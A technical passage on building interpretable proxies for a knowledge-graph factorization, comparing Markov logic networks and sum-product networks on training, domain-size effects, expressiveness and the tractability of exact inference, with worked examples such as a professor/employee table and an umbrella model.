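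To use an MLN as a proxy, someone has to find formulas and weights that match the original model. The simplest approach would follow the 2015 experiment and treat the model's thresholded answers as a database. These are hard targets. Training then adjusts each weight by comparing two counts:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\log P_w(x) = n_i(x) - \mathbb{E}_w[n_i]$$

The first count is the number of true groundings of formula *i* in the database, and the second is the expected number under the MLN's current weights. If all three weights in the professor example start at zero, the MLN gives each row a probability of 0.25. Under these probabilities, the rule should hold for 75% of pairs and each relation for 50%, but the figures in the database are 98%, 20% and 38%. The first step therefore raises the rule's weight and lowers the other two. With complete data there are no misleading local optima,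 so this process leads to the best weights for the given formulas.

Computing the expected counts is the slow part of training because it requires inference over the whole network at every step. Richardson and Domingos tried to estimate the counts by random sampling on a database about a university computer science department, in which 3,380 of about four million possible facts were true. The sampling had not converged after 24 hours, and they estimated that full training would take 20 to 400 days.

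They switched to pseudo-likelihood, which took 16 minutes. Pseudo-likelihood is the product of each fact's probability given the true values of all its neighbours, so computing it requires no inference over the whole network. Each probability has the form of a logistic regression on counts of true formulas, so the method resembles Galárraga's weighted rules for embeddings, except that all the relations share one set of weights. Besold and colleagues warn that pseudo-likelihood may handle long chains of evidence poorly. A proxy trained this way might match the original model well when a single fact is missing, but less well when it has to infer several facts in a row.

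Thresholding the scores loses the same information here as it did for the tree. Richardson and Domingos advise people who set weights by hand to write down how often each formula should hold, treat these numbers as observed frequencies, and learn the weights from them. The original model's scores could supply these frequencies as soft targets, which would avoid thresholding. For a single relation, the frequency is the average score. The frequency of a rule is harder to calculate because it depends on the probability of a combination of facts, and a matrix factorization scores each fact separately. Suppose it gives one pair 0.9 for "professor at" and 0.6 for "employee at". If the two facts are independent once the scores are known, the pair violates the rule with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. With hard targets, both facts count as true and the pair doesn't violate the rule. Both the independence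 and the reading of a 0.9 score as a 90% chance are assumptions.

### Finding the formulas

In the same experiment, Richardson and Domingos compared formulas written by people with formulas found by a program. Four volunteers from the department supplied 96 formulas, such as "each student has at most one advisor". The task was to predict who advised whom, scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better. The results below are for the case where all the other relations were known.

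| Source of the formulas | With learned weights | As pure logic |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 0.215 | 0.059 |
| CLAUDIEN, a rule-learning program | 0.035 | 0.048 |
| Both | 0.152 | 0.037 |

For comparison, a naive Bayes classifier scored 0.054 and a Bayesian network 0.015. The weights more than tripled the score of the volunteers' formulas. But they slightly lowered the score of the formulas that CLAUDIEN found, and adding those formulas to the volunteers' made the MLN worse.

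These figures measure accuracy about a real department, not fidelity to a model. They are still discouraging for proxies, because nobody can write down in advance what an opaque model has learned. No volunteer would have suggested the formula "Move to ⇒ contained by". A proxy has to rely on formulas found by search, and in this experiment adding weights to those formulas gained nothing. However, CLAUDIEN searched for clauses without considering how they would work together in an MLN, and researchers have since designed search algorithms specifically for Markov logic, so the result may be due more to CLAUDIEN than to Markov logic.

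### Why the number of objects matters

Consider an MLN with a single formula, R(x) ∧ Q, with weight 1. Let Q mean that it is raining in a town, and R(x) that person *x* is carrying an umbrella. If it is raining, each person contributes a factor of *e* to a world if they have an umbrella and 1 if they don't, or 1 + *e* in total. If it is dry, the total is 2. For a town of *n* people, the odds of rain are therefore

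$$\left(\frac{1+e}{2}\right)^n \approx 1.86^n$$

The probability of rain is 0.65 with one person in the town and 0.998 with ten. It rises only because the town has more people, since no one has looked outside or seen an umbrella.

Poole, Buchman and colleagues show in *Population Size Extrapolation in Relational Probabilistic Modelling* that, in general, when a fact like Q is connected to a whole population in this simple way, its probability either doesn't depend on the population's size or approaches 0 or 1 as the population grows. A Bayesian network with an arrow from rain to each umbrella avoids the problem, because the probabilities of having and not having an umbrella add up to 1 whether or not it rains.

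Some formulas are safe in an MLN too. Jaeger and Schulte (2018), in *Inference, Learning, and Population Size*, connect the problem to projectivity, a statistical property that makes predictions robust to changes in domain size. They identify types of formula that guarantee it but call the conditions restrictive. According to Weitkämper (2021), in *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression*, the safe MLNs correspond to a class defined by Singla and Domingos, in which every variable of a formula appears in each of its parts. The professor rule meets this condition because both relations apply to the same *x* and *y*. The birthplace isn't a variable in "nationality", so the birthplace rule doesn't meet the condition, although it is the kind of rule that gives an MLN an advantage over the 2015 tree.

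A proxy for a finished factorization can avoid this issue because the factorization covers a fixed set of entities. If the MLN is fitted to all of them and used only for them, the domain never changes. But the number of groundings grows so fast with the number of entities that people may be tempted to fit the MLN to a sample. Weights fitted to a sample of 500 entities may give quite different probabilities on the full set of 50,000. For the same reason, comparing the weights of two proxies fitted to domains of different sizes could be misleading.

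Large domains also weaken strong rules. For a fixed set of objects, a satisfiable formula with a large enough weight almost certainly holds without exception. Koponen studied a formula that forbids an object from being linked to all of several others. The probability that this formula has no exceptions falls to zero as the domain grows, however large its weight.

### Attempts to correct for domain size

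An early remedy, adaptive MLNs, makes each weight a function of the domain size and learns that function from databases of different sizes. *Domain Aware Markov Logic Networks* (Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2018) proposes a fixed correction instead. For each relation in a formula, the method counts how many groundings affect any one fact of that relation, then divides the formula's weight by the largest count. In the umbrella example, rain appears in *n* groundings, so the weight becomes 1/*n*.

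They tested this on artificial data about friends who tend to share smoking habits. The training sets had 20 to 100 people and the test sets 50 to 1,000. The task was to predict the remaining facts from all the friendships and half of the smoking habits. Ordinary MLNs, adaptive MLNs and the new method did equally well on small test sets. As the number of people grew, the first two got drastically worse, while the new method declined much less.

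The correction solves one problem in the umbrella example and creates another.

| People | Chance of rain, weight 1 | Chance of rain, weight 1/*n* | Chance of an umbrella if it rains, weight 1 | Chance of an umbrella if it rains, weight 1/*n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 100 | above 0.999 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The chance of rain is now stable, but rain hardly affects whether people carry umbrellas any more (half of them carry one when it's dry). Weitkämper proved that in some MLNs with corrected weights, the probability of certain facts in a very large domain doesn't depend on the original weight at all. He attributes this to each formula having a single correction, even though its relations can have very different numbers of connections.

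Koponen adds that no known correction works for all formulas, and that some MLNs need no correction. She also asks why the probabilities from any particular correction should count as correct.

The newest results make a general solution look unlikely. Tousinejad and Koponen (2026), in *Random coloured digraphs defined by a Markov logic network*, studied MLNs with one property and one relation between pairs of objects. They found sets of formulas for which an arbitrarily small change in the weights completely changes the MLN's behaviour in large domains. With some weights, almost certainly every object has the property. With others, the probability is about one half that every object has it and one half that none do. With others still, the probability of some statements does not converge as the domain grows. Small weights can have such large effects because a formula about pairs has *n*² groundings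 in a domain of *n* objects. Dividing the weights by *n* removes the instability, but in the limit the weights then have no effect on the probability of any first-order statement. For MLNs this simple, at least, a short calculation from the weights shows which case applies.

Another option is to go back to a model with arrows. *Relational Logistic Regression* (Kazemi, Buchman and colleagues) also uses weighted formulas, but only to define the probability of each relation given its parents. Weitkämper shows that if the weights in such a model are scaled by domain size, they still affect its probabilities in large domains, and he gives an algorithm for computing the limits. He considers scaled weights ideal for a model trained on a random sample of a larger dataset, such as a proxy fitted to some of a factorization's entities. The arrows again must not form loops, so the model can't directly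 express that each person's chance of flu depends on everyone else's.

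## What does a sum-product network add to a Bayesian network?

A sum-product network (SPN) is a graph of additions and multiplications that computes a joint probability. Its nodes represent steps in a calculation rather than just variables, as in a Bayesian network, so the size of an SPN shows how long an exact answer will take. An SPN can also use different dependencies in different cases, which the single tree in the 2015 experiment could not. But it usually needs more nodes than a Bayesian network to represent the same distribution, and like that tree, it has no counterpart to the variables *x* and *y* in a rule.

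### Sums, products and leaves

The partition function makes exact inference in a Markov logic network slow because it has a term for every possible world. Poon and Domingos (2012), in *Sum-Product Networks*, started from the fact that a sum with very many terms can have a short form. Multiplying out

$$(a_1 + b_1)(a_2 + b_2)\cdots(a_{20} + b_{20})$$

gives more than a million terms, but computing it as it stands takes 20 additions and 19 multiplications. Exact inference in a graphical model amounts to looking for a short form like this, and there may not be one. Poon and Domingos proposed learning a model that is in the short form from the start.

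The leaves of an SPN are simple distributions over one variable, such as "'employee at' is true with probability 0.9". A product node multiplies the values of its children, the nodes that feed into it. A sum node multiplies each child's value by a weight and adds up the results. The weights can't be negative, and they normally add up to 1 at each sum node. Given a value for every variable, the calculation runs upwards from the leaves to a single root, whose value is the probability of that combination of values.

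To sum out a variable, set all its leaves to 1 and run the same calculation. This gives the correct marginal probability if the circuit meets two conditions:

- the children of a sum all cover the same variables (completeness, also called smoothness);
- the children of a product have no variables in common (decomposability).

A product of "is a professor" and "is not a professor" breaks the second condition. It is 0 for every pair, since nobody is both, but setting the two leaves to 1 gives a total of 1. A sum that puts weight 0.5 on "is a professor" and 0.5 on "is an employee" breaks the first. Its values for the four possible combinations add up to 2, but setting the leaves to 1 gives 1. (Poon and Domingos used a slightly weaker condition for products. París, Sánchez-Cauce and Díez (2020), in the survey *Sum-product networks*, prefer decomposability because it is more intuitive and suffices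 in practice.)

### The professor table as two circuits

Let *p* be 1 if a pair is a professor pair and 0 otherwise, and let *p̄* be the reverse. Let *e* and *ē* do the same for "employee at". The first circuit splits on "professor at":

$$S_1 = 0.2\,p\,(0.9e + 0.1\bar e) + 0.8\,\bar p\,(0.25e + 0.75\bar e)$$

These are the same numbers as in the two-node Bayesian network. The second circuit splits on a hidden variable, which divides the pairs into two groups without names:

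$$S_2 = 0.25\,(0.8p + 0.2\bar p)(0.9e + 0.1\bar e) + 0.75\,\bar p\,(0.207e + 0.793\bar e)$$

A quarter of pairs belong to the first group, where 80% are professor pairs and 90% are employee pairs. The other group contains no professors, and about 20.7% of its pairs are employee pairs. Within each group the two relations are independent. Both circuits give the original table:

| Professor at | Employee at | First circuit | Second circuit | Result |
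|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.18 |
| yes | no | 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.02 |
| no | yes | 0.8 × 0.25 | 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.207 | 0.20 |
| no | no | 0.8 × 0.75 | 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.793 | 0.60 |

The second circuit is one of many, because the first group's share can be anything from 0.2 to about 0.42, as long as the other numbers change to match. At 0.2, the group consists of exactly the professors, and the second circuit is identical to the first.

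Poon and Domingos interpret every sum node as a hidden variable that the circuit has summed out. París and colleagues point out that some sum nodes instead represent a variable of the model, as the root of the first circuit does. In *On the Latent Variable Interpretation in Sum-Product Networks*, Peharz, Gens and colleagues (2016) showed that the original argument for the hidden-variable interpretation conflicts with completeness because it adds leaves for the hidden variables. Adding some further sum nodes restores completeness.

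A conditional probability takes two upward passes. To find the probability that an employee is a professor, we set *p* and *e* to 1 and *p̄* and *ē* to 0. Both circuits return 0.18. We then sum out "professor at" by setting *p̄* to 1 as well. The first circuit returns 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.38, and the second returns 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.207, which is also 0.38. The answer is 0.18 / 0.38, or about 0.47. With two variables, this is no faster than Bayes' rule. In a large SPN, each pass still takes time proportional to the number of links, whereas the known exact algorithms for Bayesian networks can take exponential time.

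### What a circuit can represent compactly

Poon and Domingos illustrate the compactness of SPNs with strings of zeros and ones that contain an even number of ones, all equally probable. A circuit can build this distribution one variable at a time. Let *E*ᵢ be the distribution over the first *i* variables when their number of ones is even, and *O*ᵢ the same when it is odd. Then

$$E_i = \tfrac12\,\bar x_i\,E_{i-1} + \tfrac12\,x_i\,O_{i-1}, \qquad O_i = \tfrac12\,\bar x_i\,O_{i-1} + \tfrac12\,x_i\,E_{i-1}$$

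Each new variable adds two sums and four products, because *E* and *O* both reuse the nodes from the previous step. For 20 variables the circuit has 37 sums and 74 products.

A flat mixture, which is a single sum over products of leaves, needs 524,288 components, one for each string with an even number of ones. Each component treats the variables as independent, so if it left any variable free to be 0 or 1, it would give some probability to a string with an odd number of ones. A Bayesian network over the same 20 variables needs a table with 524,288 rows, because the last variable depends on all 19 others whatever the order of the arrows. The network can avoid this by adding hidden variables that track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, as the circuit does.

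Depth matters as well as sharing. Martens and Medabalimi (2014), in *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks*, consider strings whose two halves are identical. Similarly, 40 relations might form 20 pairs of exact synonyms, like "works for" and "is employed by", with all combinations that respect the synonyms equally probable. A product of 20 small sums, one for each pair, represents this distribution exactly. A flat mixture needs at least 2²⁰ components, or over a million.

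Allowing some error doesn't help the flat mixture much. Martens and Medabalimi show that it still needs more than 87,000 components if it may put up to a quarter of its probability on combinations where synonyms disagree, while the correct combinations stay within a factor of two of each other. This matters for proxies because they only have to be approximately faithful. (A Bayesian network copes easily here, with one arrow per pair of synonyms, so in this example the deeper circuit has an advantage only over the flat mixture.)

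### Different dependencies in different cases

The earlier two-team example, which the 2015 tree got wrong, shows a more practical advantage. A circuit can represent the three cases directly, with weights of 0.90 for "no game", 0.05 for "played and won" and 0.05 for "played and lost". A Bayesian network can also do this if "lose to" has both "play" and "win against" as parents.

If there was no game, winning and losing are both false, so learning about one gives no new information about the other. If there was a game, each determines the other. Independence that holds only when another variable has a particular value is called context-specific independence. A Bayesian network's arrows are the same in every context, so its graph can't show this kind of independence, and an ordinary probability table may repeat the same number in many rows.

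*On the Relationship between Sum-Product Networks and Bayesian Networks* (Zhao, Melibari and Poupart, 2015) uses a function of four true-or-false variables to show how repetitive a table can be. The table has 16 rows but only four distinct values. For instance, if the first two variables are true, the value is 0.1 whatever the other two are. A decision tree for this function needs six tests, because one group of tests appears on two branches. A decision diagram, in which branches can rejoin, needs four.

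### Translating between circuits and Bayesian networks

Zhao and colleagues use decision diagrams to turn any complete and decomposable SPN into a Bayesian network. Their algorithm creates a hidden variable for every sum node and draws arrows from it to all the observed variables below that node. The sum node's weights become the hidden variable's probabilities. Each observed variable gets a decision diagram, which traces the choices that lead down through the SPN to that variable's leaves. The algorithm's running time and the size of the resulting network grow at most in proportion to the size of the SPN times the number of variables.

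Translating the second professor circuit gives a network with arrows from a hidden group variable to "professor at" and "employee at". Translating the first gives a network of the same shape, but its hidden variable duplicates "professor at". The algorithm does not detect the duplication, so its output can be more complicated than the simplest equivalent network.

Decision diagrams matter more for larger circuits. In the circuit for strings with an even number of ones, all 37 sums lie above the first variable. That variable therefore has 37 hidden parents, and an ordinary table for it would need about 137 billion rows, while its decision diagram needs only 37 tests. Zhao and colleagues conclude that SPNs are no more powerful than Bayesian networks with decision diagrams, meaning that no distribution has a polynomial-size SPN but needs an exponential-size Bayesian network of this kind. The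 advantage of SPNs over Bayesian networks with ordinary tables comes from shared, context-specific structure that a Bayesian network can also have.

In the other direction, the size of an SPN built from a Bayesian network with tables can be exponential in the network's treewidth, which roughly measures how many variables an exact calculation must consider together. A tree has a treewidth of 1, so its SPN stays small. The 2015 tree over 4,111 relations becomes a circuit with 8,221 sums, one for every number in the tree's tables. So an SPN of moderate size can always be at least as faithful as that tree.

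### What circuits cannot represent compactly

Poon and Domingos found that essentially all known tractable models could be cast as SPNs. Martens and Medabalimi proved that this does not extend to every tractable distribution. Their counterexample uses a set of towns in which a road can join any two. A spanning tree is a set of roads that connects all the towns without forming a loop. With four towns, there are six possible roads and 16 spanning trees. The distribution gives every spanning tree the same probability and every other set of roads a probability of zero.

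This distribution's marginal probabilities are easy to compute, because a classical theorem reduces counting spanning trees to computing a determinant. But an SPN for it must be exponentially large in *m*, however deep it is. The proof rewrites an SPN with *s* nodes as a sum of at most *s*² terms. Each term is the product of two functions that divide the roads between them, with at least a third of the roads going to each. Many triangles of towns then have roads on both sides of the division, so neither function depends on all three roads of such a triangle. To give loops a probability of zero, at least one of the functions must therefore be zero in many cases where there is no loop. Each term then covers only a tiny fraction of the spanning trees, so covering them all takes exponentially many terms.

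The result has little bearing on circuits of practical size. The proven minimum is 2 to the power of *m*/30,240, which passes a million only at around 600,000 towns, although Martens and Medabalimi expect that a tighter analysis would lower the constant substantially. The distribution is also unlike any in the 2015 experiment, where a proxy described the relations of one pair of entities at a time. A proxy for a whole network of links, such as an organisation chart, might have to represent a constraint of this kind.

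Later researchers have designed representations that avoid the limit. Zhang, Juba and Van den Broeck, in *Probabilistic Generating Circuits*, store probabilities in the coefficients of a polynomial. Their circuits can be much smaller than any equivalent SPN, and can compactly represent determinantal point processes, a family that includes the spanning-tree distribution. (Circuits with negative weights are another extension.)

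Poon and Domingos say that whether ordinary SPNs are good enough for real problems is an empirical question. In their experiments on completing half-covered photographs, SPNs had a mean squared error of 3,551 when the left half was missing, compared with 9,043 for deep Boltzmann machines, a kind of neural network that needs approximate inference. On the CIFAR-10 image classification benchmark, París and colleagues report 84% accuracy for an SPN in 2012, one of the best scores at the time, and 99.3% for later neural networks. These figures measure accuracy on images, and part of the CIFAR-10 gap may be due to differences in training rather than to what SPNs can represent.

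### Learning a circuit from samples

The first SPNs had a fixed structure, and training adjusted only the weights. Gens and Domingos introduced a way to learn the structure too, known as LearnSPN, in *Learning the Structure of Sum-Product Networks* (2013). It takes a table with a row for each example and a column for each variable, and repeats two steps:

1. Test whether the columns fall into groups that are approximately independent of each other. If they do, create a product node and continue with each group of columns separately.
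2. If they don't, divide the rows into clusters of similar examples. Create a sum node, weight each cluster by its share of the rows, and continue with each cluster separately.

A single column becomes a leaf. If only a few rows are left, the algorithm treats all the remaining columns as independent.

Among 200 person-university pairs in the proportions of the professor table, 36 are both professor and employee, 4 are professor only, 40 are employee only and 120 are neither. The two columns are clearly dependent, so LearnSPN clusters the rows. If it separates the 40 professors from the other 160 pairs, it produces the first circuit. If the table has other columns, they might lead it to put ten non-professors, nine of them employees, in the same cluster as the professors. The clusters then have 50 and 150 rows, and LearnSPN produces the second circuit for these two relations.

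LearnSPN's independence test compares two columns at a time. In strings of three or more binary variables with an even number of ones, any two variables are independent, so the test detects no dependence. LearnSPN can therefore miss a pattern that an SPN could represent compactly.

Learned circuits can also be large. *Deep Compression of Sum-Product Networks on Tensor Networks* (2018) reports that LearnSPN with default settings produced 19 layers and 1,420 leaves for NLTCS, a standard dataset with 16 variables. By comparison, a tree-shaped Bayesian network over 16 yes-or-no variables has 31 parameters. LearnSPN's circuits are large partly because it never revisits an earlier division, so it can't reuse a part of the circuit in two places. Martens and Medabalimi prove that some distributions with a small SPN need one of more than polynomial size if no node may have two parents, as in LearnSPN's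 circuits.

París and colleagues describe several remedies. SearchSPN lets nodes have several parents, and its circuits had, on average, about a tenth as many nodes as LearnSPN's. Another variant stops dividing the table earlier and puts a tree-shaped Bayesian network at each leaf. It builds these trees from mutual information, as with the 2015 tree, so the result combines many such trees, each for a different cluster. *A Minimalistic Approach to Sum-Product Network Learning for Real Applications* (2016) simplifies LearnSPN. Its method, MiniSPN, tries only two clusters at a time, can handle missing data and needs no search over settings.

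To build a proxy, one would fill the table with the original model's outputs. If that model can generate complete examples, each example becomes a row. For a matrix factorization, the rows would be pairs of entities and the columns would be relations. Drawing each entry at random, with the factorization's score as the probability of "true", would keep the information that thresholding loses. If every professor had a score of 0.55 for "employee at", that relation would be true in about 55% of the sampled professor rows. Like the soft targets for Markov logic networks, this sampling treats scores as probabilities and the facts about one pair as independent given the scores.

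Samples also help with the shortage of rows deep in the circuit, where each cluster holds only a small part of the table. TREPAN dealt with the same problem in decision trees by generating new inputs for each branch. A model that generates examples could supply more rows for small clusters in the same way. A factorization can give extra random draws for each pair, but it can't supply new kinds of pair because it has vectors only for the entities it was trained on.

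### Cutset networks and hidden Markov models

SPNs are one kind of probabilistic circuit. *Probabilistic Circuits*, by Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck, uses this term for any graph that builds a joint distribution from sums and products of simpler distributions, and shows that many separately invented models fit the definition.

A cutset network starts as a decision tree that splits on named variables. Each branch ends in a tree-shaped Bayesian network over the remaining variables. In circuit form, each split becomes a sum with one child for each value of the variable, and the Bayesian networks become circuits as before. The first professor circuit is a very small cutset network, with one split and one variable left on each branch. In the example of the teams, a cutset network could first split on whether they played, then link "win against" directly to "lose to" on the "yes" branch. Each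 branch can have a different tree, so the same set of links doesn't have to apply in all cases.

For any complete example, only one branch of a cutset network has a nonzero value. Sidheekh and Natarajan (2024), in *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models*, call circuits with this property deterministic. Their best weights come from counting, as with 40 professors out of 200 pairs, and some other queries also become tractable. The second professor circuit is not deterministic, because a pair that is only an employee pair could belong to either group, so learning its weights takes repeated adjustment.

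A hidden Markov model describes a sequence, such as the words in a sentence, using a hidden state that changes at random from one position to the next. Each word depends only on the current state. The standard algorithm for computing a sentence's probability keeps one number per state. At each position, it updates each number by taking a weighted sum of the previous numbers and multiplying it by the probability of the next word given that state. Written out, these sums and products form a circuit. Martens and Medabalimi show that such calculations need on the order of *nk*² nodes for a sequence of length *n* with *k* states, so 50 words and 100 states would need around 500,000. The circuit for strings with an even number of ones works in much the same way, with "even so far" and "odd so far" as its two states.

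### Why a plain SPN has no objects or relations

*Learning Relational Sum-Product Networks* (Nath and Domingos, 2015) describes SPNs as propositional, meaning that they have a fixed list of variables and treat examples as independent. In a proxy for the 2015 factorization, each variable would be a relation and each example a pair of entities. The SPN could represent how "professor at", "historian at" and "employee at" combine for a single pair, but not the birthplace rule, which connects facts about three different pairs.

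Giving every individual fact its own variable would get around this in principle, but friendships among 1,000 people would take a million variables. The circuit also couldn't represent a regularity once and apply it to everyone, as a formula in Markov logic does, and a new person would need new variables. LearnSPN has a related difficulty with examples of different sizes. Nath and Domingos point out that if each example is a country and its people, the number of columns differs between rows. They developed relational SPNs, which act as templates for circuits, to deal with this.

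## Which questions can each representation answer exactly?

Rules, tree-shaped Bayesian networks and sum-product networks (SPNs) can answer the questions in a typical fidelity test quickly and exactly. Markov logic networks (MLNs) often can't, which is why Sánchez and colleagues didn't use them in 2015. They thought probabilistic logic might balance readability and fidelity well, but intractable inference makes its fidelity hard to measure. If an MLN's approximate answer differs from the factorization's, either the MLN or the approximation could be the cause.

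The 2015 proxies had 4,111 yes-or-no variables for each pair of entities. An MLN's partition function has a term for each of the 2⁴¹¹¹ combinations of their values. That number has 1,238 digits, so there are too many terms to add one by one. Formulas with a third entity, such as the birthplace rule, connect different pairs, which must then share a single distribution. With 1,000 entities, that distribution would cover about four billion variables.

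If the model has enough structure, there is no need to add up the terms one at a time. The 2015 tree has the same 4,111 variables, but computing a marginal probability from it takes only a few thousand steps. Sidheekh and Natarajan stress that tractability depends on the query as well as the model, so a representation that is tractable for one kind of question may not be for another.

### Marginal, conditional and MAP queries

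In the professor example, a marginal query could compute the share of pairs that are employee pairs (38%), and a conditional query could compute the share of those that are also professor pairs (47%). A MAP query finds the most probable completion of the evidence. For an employee pair, this is "not a professor", because the joint probability of being an employee pair but not a professor pair (0.20) is higher than that of being both (0.18).

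| Representation | Marginal | Conditional | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | No probabilities | Forward chaining finds what follows from the given facts | No ranking of worlds |
| Bayesian network | Linear time for a tree, exponential in treewidth in general | Same | Same |
| Markov logic network | #P-hard in general | #P-hard in general, but easy for one fact given all the others | NP-hard in general |
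| Sum-product network | One pass | Two passes | One pass if deterministic, NP-hard in general |

Forward chaining produced the rules' predictions in 2015. Each of the 4,086 rules can add at most one fact to a given pair, so the process soon stops. It is fast partly because it can answer few questions. For example, it doesn't reason backwards from "not an employee" to "not a professor".

For a Bayesian network with yes-or-no variables and treewidth *w*, the standard exact method needs a table with 2ʷ⁺¹ entries, which is four for a tree and about two billion for a treewidth of 30. Domingos and Webb (2012) say in *A Tractable First-Order Probabilistic Logic* that few real domains fit a low-treewidth graph well, and that even approximate inference is NP-hard in general.

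MLNs have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Sun, Klipfel and colleagues (2026), in *A Fast Model Counting Algorithm for Two-Variable Logic*, point out that grounding the formulas takes only polynomial time, but computing with the grounded formulas is #P-hard in general. #P is the class of counting problems in which each solution is easy to check. A fast algorithm for any #P-hard problem would also give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. A MAP query doesn't need the partition function, because dividing every world's score by the same number doesn't change which world scores highest, but finding that world is still NP-hard.

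People therefore usually approximate. *Symmetric Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (Beame, Gribkoff and colleagues, 2014) reports that the standard MLN programs of the time used a sampling method whose guarantees depend on drawing uniformly from the solutions to a set of constraints. But the sampler in these programs doesn't guarantee uniformity, and its estimates are highly inaccurate in some known examples.

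Still, two kinds of fidelity test would be feasible with an MLN. The first computes the probability of one fact at a time given all the others, which takes no more computation than it does in pseudo-likelihood training. The second uses an MLN whose formulas connect few relations. Turning the 2015 rules into weighted formulas would create at most 4,086 links among 4,111 relations, about as many as in the tree. If those links formed few loops, exact inference would take little computation. Sánchez and colleagues did not report how the rules were connected, so it's unclear whether intractability would have been a problem in their experiment.

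### Why exact MAP needs determinism

An SPN sums out variables in one pass. Replacing every sum with a maximum also finds the most probable completion in one pass, but only if the circuit is deterministic, as a cutset network is. In a deterministic circuit, at most one branch of each sum is nonzero for any complete example.

The two circuits for the professor table show why. The deterministic circuit splits on "professor at". For an employee pair, it compares 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for a professor with 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 for a non-professor, and correctly chooses "not a professor".

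The other circuit divides the pairs into two unnamed groups. Its maximum in the group with professors is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.18, for a professor. Its maximum in the other group is 0.75 × 0.207, or about 0.155, for a non-professor. The method wrongly chooses "professor" because it takes the larger maximum instead of adding probabilities across the groups. Non-professor employees have a total probability of 0.20, with 0.045 in the first group and 0.155 in the second.

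Nath and Domingos treat an SPN's sums as hidden variables and write that its most probable state takes linear time to compute. This is true if the state includes the hidden group, in which case the method above finds the most probable combination of group and relations. But someone comparing a proxy with a factorization usually wants the most probable relations, whatever the group.

### Counting interchangeable objects together

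Lifted inference avoids grounding by handling interchangeable objects as a group. The umbrella example used this idea to give the odds of rain without listing who was carrying an umbrella.

A formula about pairs of people takes only slightly more work. Suppose an MLN has one formula, "friends of smokers smoke", with weight *w*:

$$\text{smokes}(x) \wedge \text{friends}(x,y) \Rightarrow \text{smokes}(y)$$

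There are *n*² possible friendships if we count each direction separately and allow people to befriend themselves. Now suppose *k* people smoke. The formula can fail only for the *k*(*n* − *k*) pairs in which *x* smokes and *y* doesn't. Each of these pairs contributes a factor of 1 if they are friends and *e*ʷ if they aren't, or 1 + *e*ʷ in total. Every other pair contributes *e*ʷ in both cases, or 2*e*ʷ in total. The partition function is therefore

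$$Z = \sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\,(1+e^w)^{k(n-k)}\,(2e^w)^{\,n^2-k(n-k)}$$

For 1,000 people, this sum has 1,001 terms, whereas the number of possible worlds is 2 to the power of 1,001,000.

The shortcut works because, once we know who smokes, no ground formula involves more than one friendship, so we can handle each friendship separately and multiply the results. "Friends of friends are friends" has a third variable and involves three friendships at once, so its partition function doesn't factor the same way.

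This difference is general. Earlier researchers had proved that weighted counting takes polynomial time in the number of objects for any formula with at most two logical variables. Beame and colleagues proved that for some formulas with three variables, counting is #P₁-hard, where #P₁ is the version of #P for problems whose only input is a number (here, the number of objects). Not every three-variable formula is hard, and they also give a polynomial-time method for one class of queries that can have more than two variables. The birthplace rule has three variables, so the two-variable guarantee doesn't cover it.

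These theorems are about hard formulas with weights attached to individual facts, and Beame and colleagues describe how to convert an MLN to that form. In the professor example, the rule "professors are employees" multiplies a world's score by 27 for each pair that satisfies it. To get the same effect, we add a new relation R with weight 1/26 and require every pair to satisfy R or the rule. If the rule fails for a pair, R must be true, which contributes 1/26. If the rule holds, R can be true or false, which contributes 1/26 + 1 = 27/26, or 27 times as much.

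Lifted inference helps with many objects but not with many relations. Beame and colleagues fix the set of relations and let only the number of objects grow. In the 2015 experiment, the calculation for a single pair of entities involved 4,111 relations, which are not interchangeable. Lifted inference would be more useful for a proxy of a knowledge graph embedding with a dozen relations and 40,000 entities.

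### How far the two-variable result extends

Counting quantifiers can express some useful constraints with two variables that would ordinarily take three. For example, "each student has at most one advisor" is ordinarily written with three: if *y* and *z* both advise *x*, then *y* and *z* are the same person. With a counting quantifier, it takes two: for every *x*, there is at most one *y* who advises *x*. Sun and colleagues describe how earlier work extended the polynomial-time result to two-variable formulas with such quantifiers. Their own algorithm is faster when the counts are large. It also allows counting by remainders, as in "everyone has an even number of friends", which ordinary counting quantifiers can't express for groups of every size.

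*Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains* (Tóth, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) lists further constraints that preserve tractability, such as requiring a relation to form a tree, contain no cycles or connect all the objects. Lifted inference can therefore handle an organisation chart that a compact SPN could not, using the same theorem about determinants that makes spanning trees easy to count.

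Tóth and colleagues studied relations that put all the objects in order, such as "older than". Inference stays polynomial with one such ordering but becomes #P₁-hard with two independent orderings. It is still polynomial with one full ordering plus a relation that gives only which object comes immediately after which in a second ordering.

### Why evidence breaks the symmetry

All these shortcuts require the objects to be interchangeable, but evidence about particular objects can distinguish them from the others. Evidence about one object at a time causes few problems. If we know that 300 particular people smoke, they form one group and everyone else forms another, and the calculation still needs only the number of smokers in each group.

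Evidence about pairs makes exact inference much harder. If we know who is friends with whom, each person may have a different set of friends, so a world's score depends on which people smoke, not just how many. *Tractable Weighted First-Order Model Counting with Bounded Treewidth Binary Evidence* (Kůla, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the formula "if *x* and *y* are linked, they are not both selected". When the links are given, counting the formula's solutions means counting a graph's independent sets, which are sets of points with no links between them. The paper's example has four points, four links and seven independent sets. Counting independent sets is #P-hard for arbitrary graphs.

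This is a serious problem for proxies of knowledge graph models because most facts in a knowledge graph are about pairs. It's also the reverse of the pattern that *On the Complexity and Approximation of Binary Evidence in Lifted Inference* (Van den Broeck and Darwiche, 2013) describes for graphical models, where more evidence typically makes inference easier. An MLN like the professor example avoids the problem because each of its formulas applies to a single pair, so each pair can be handled separately.

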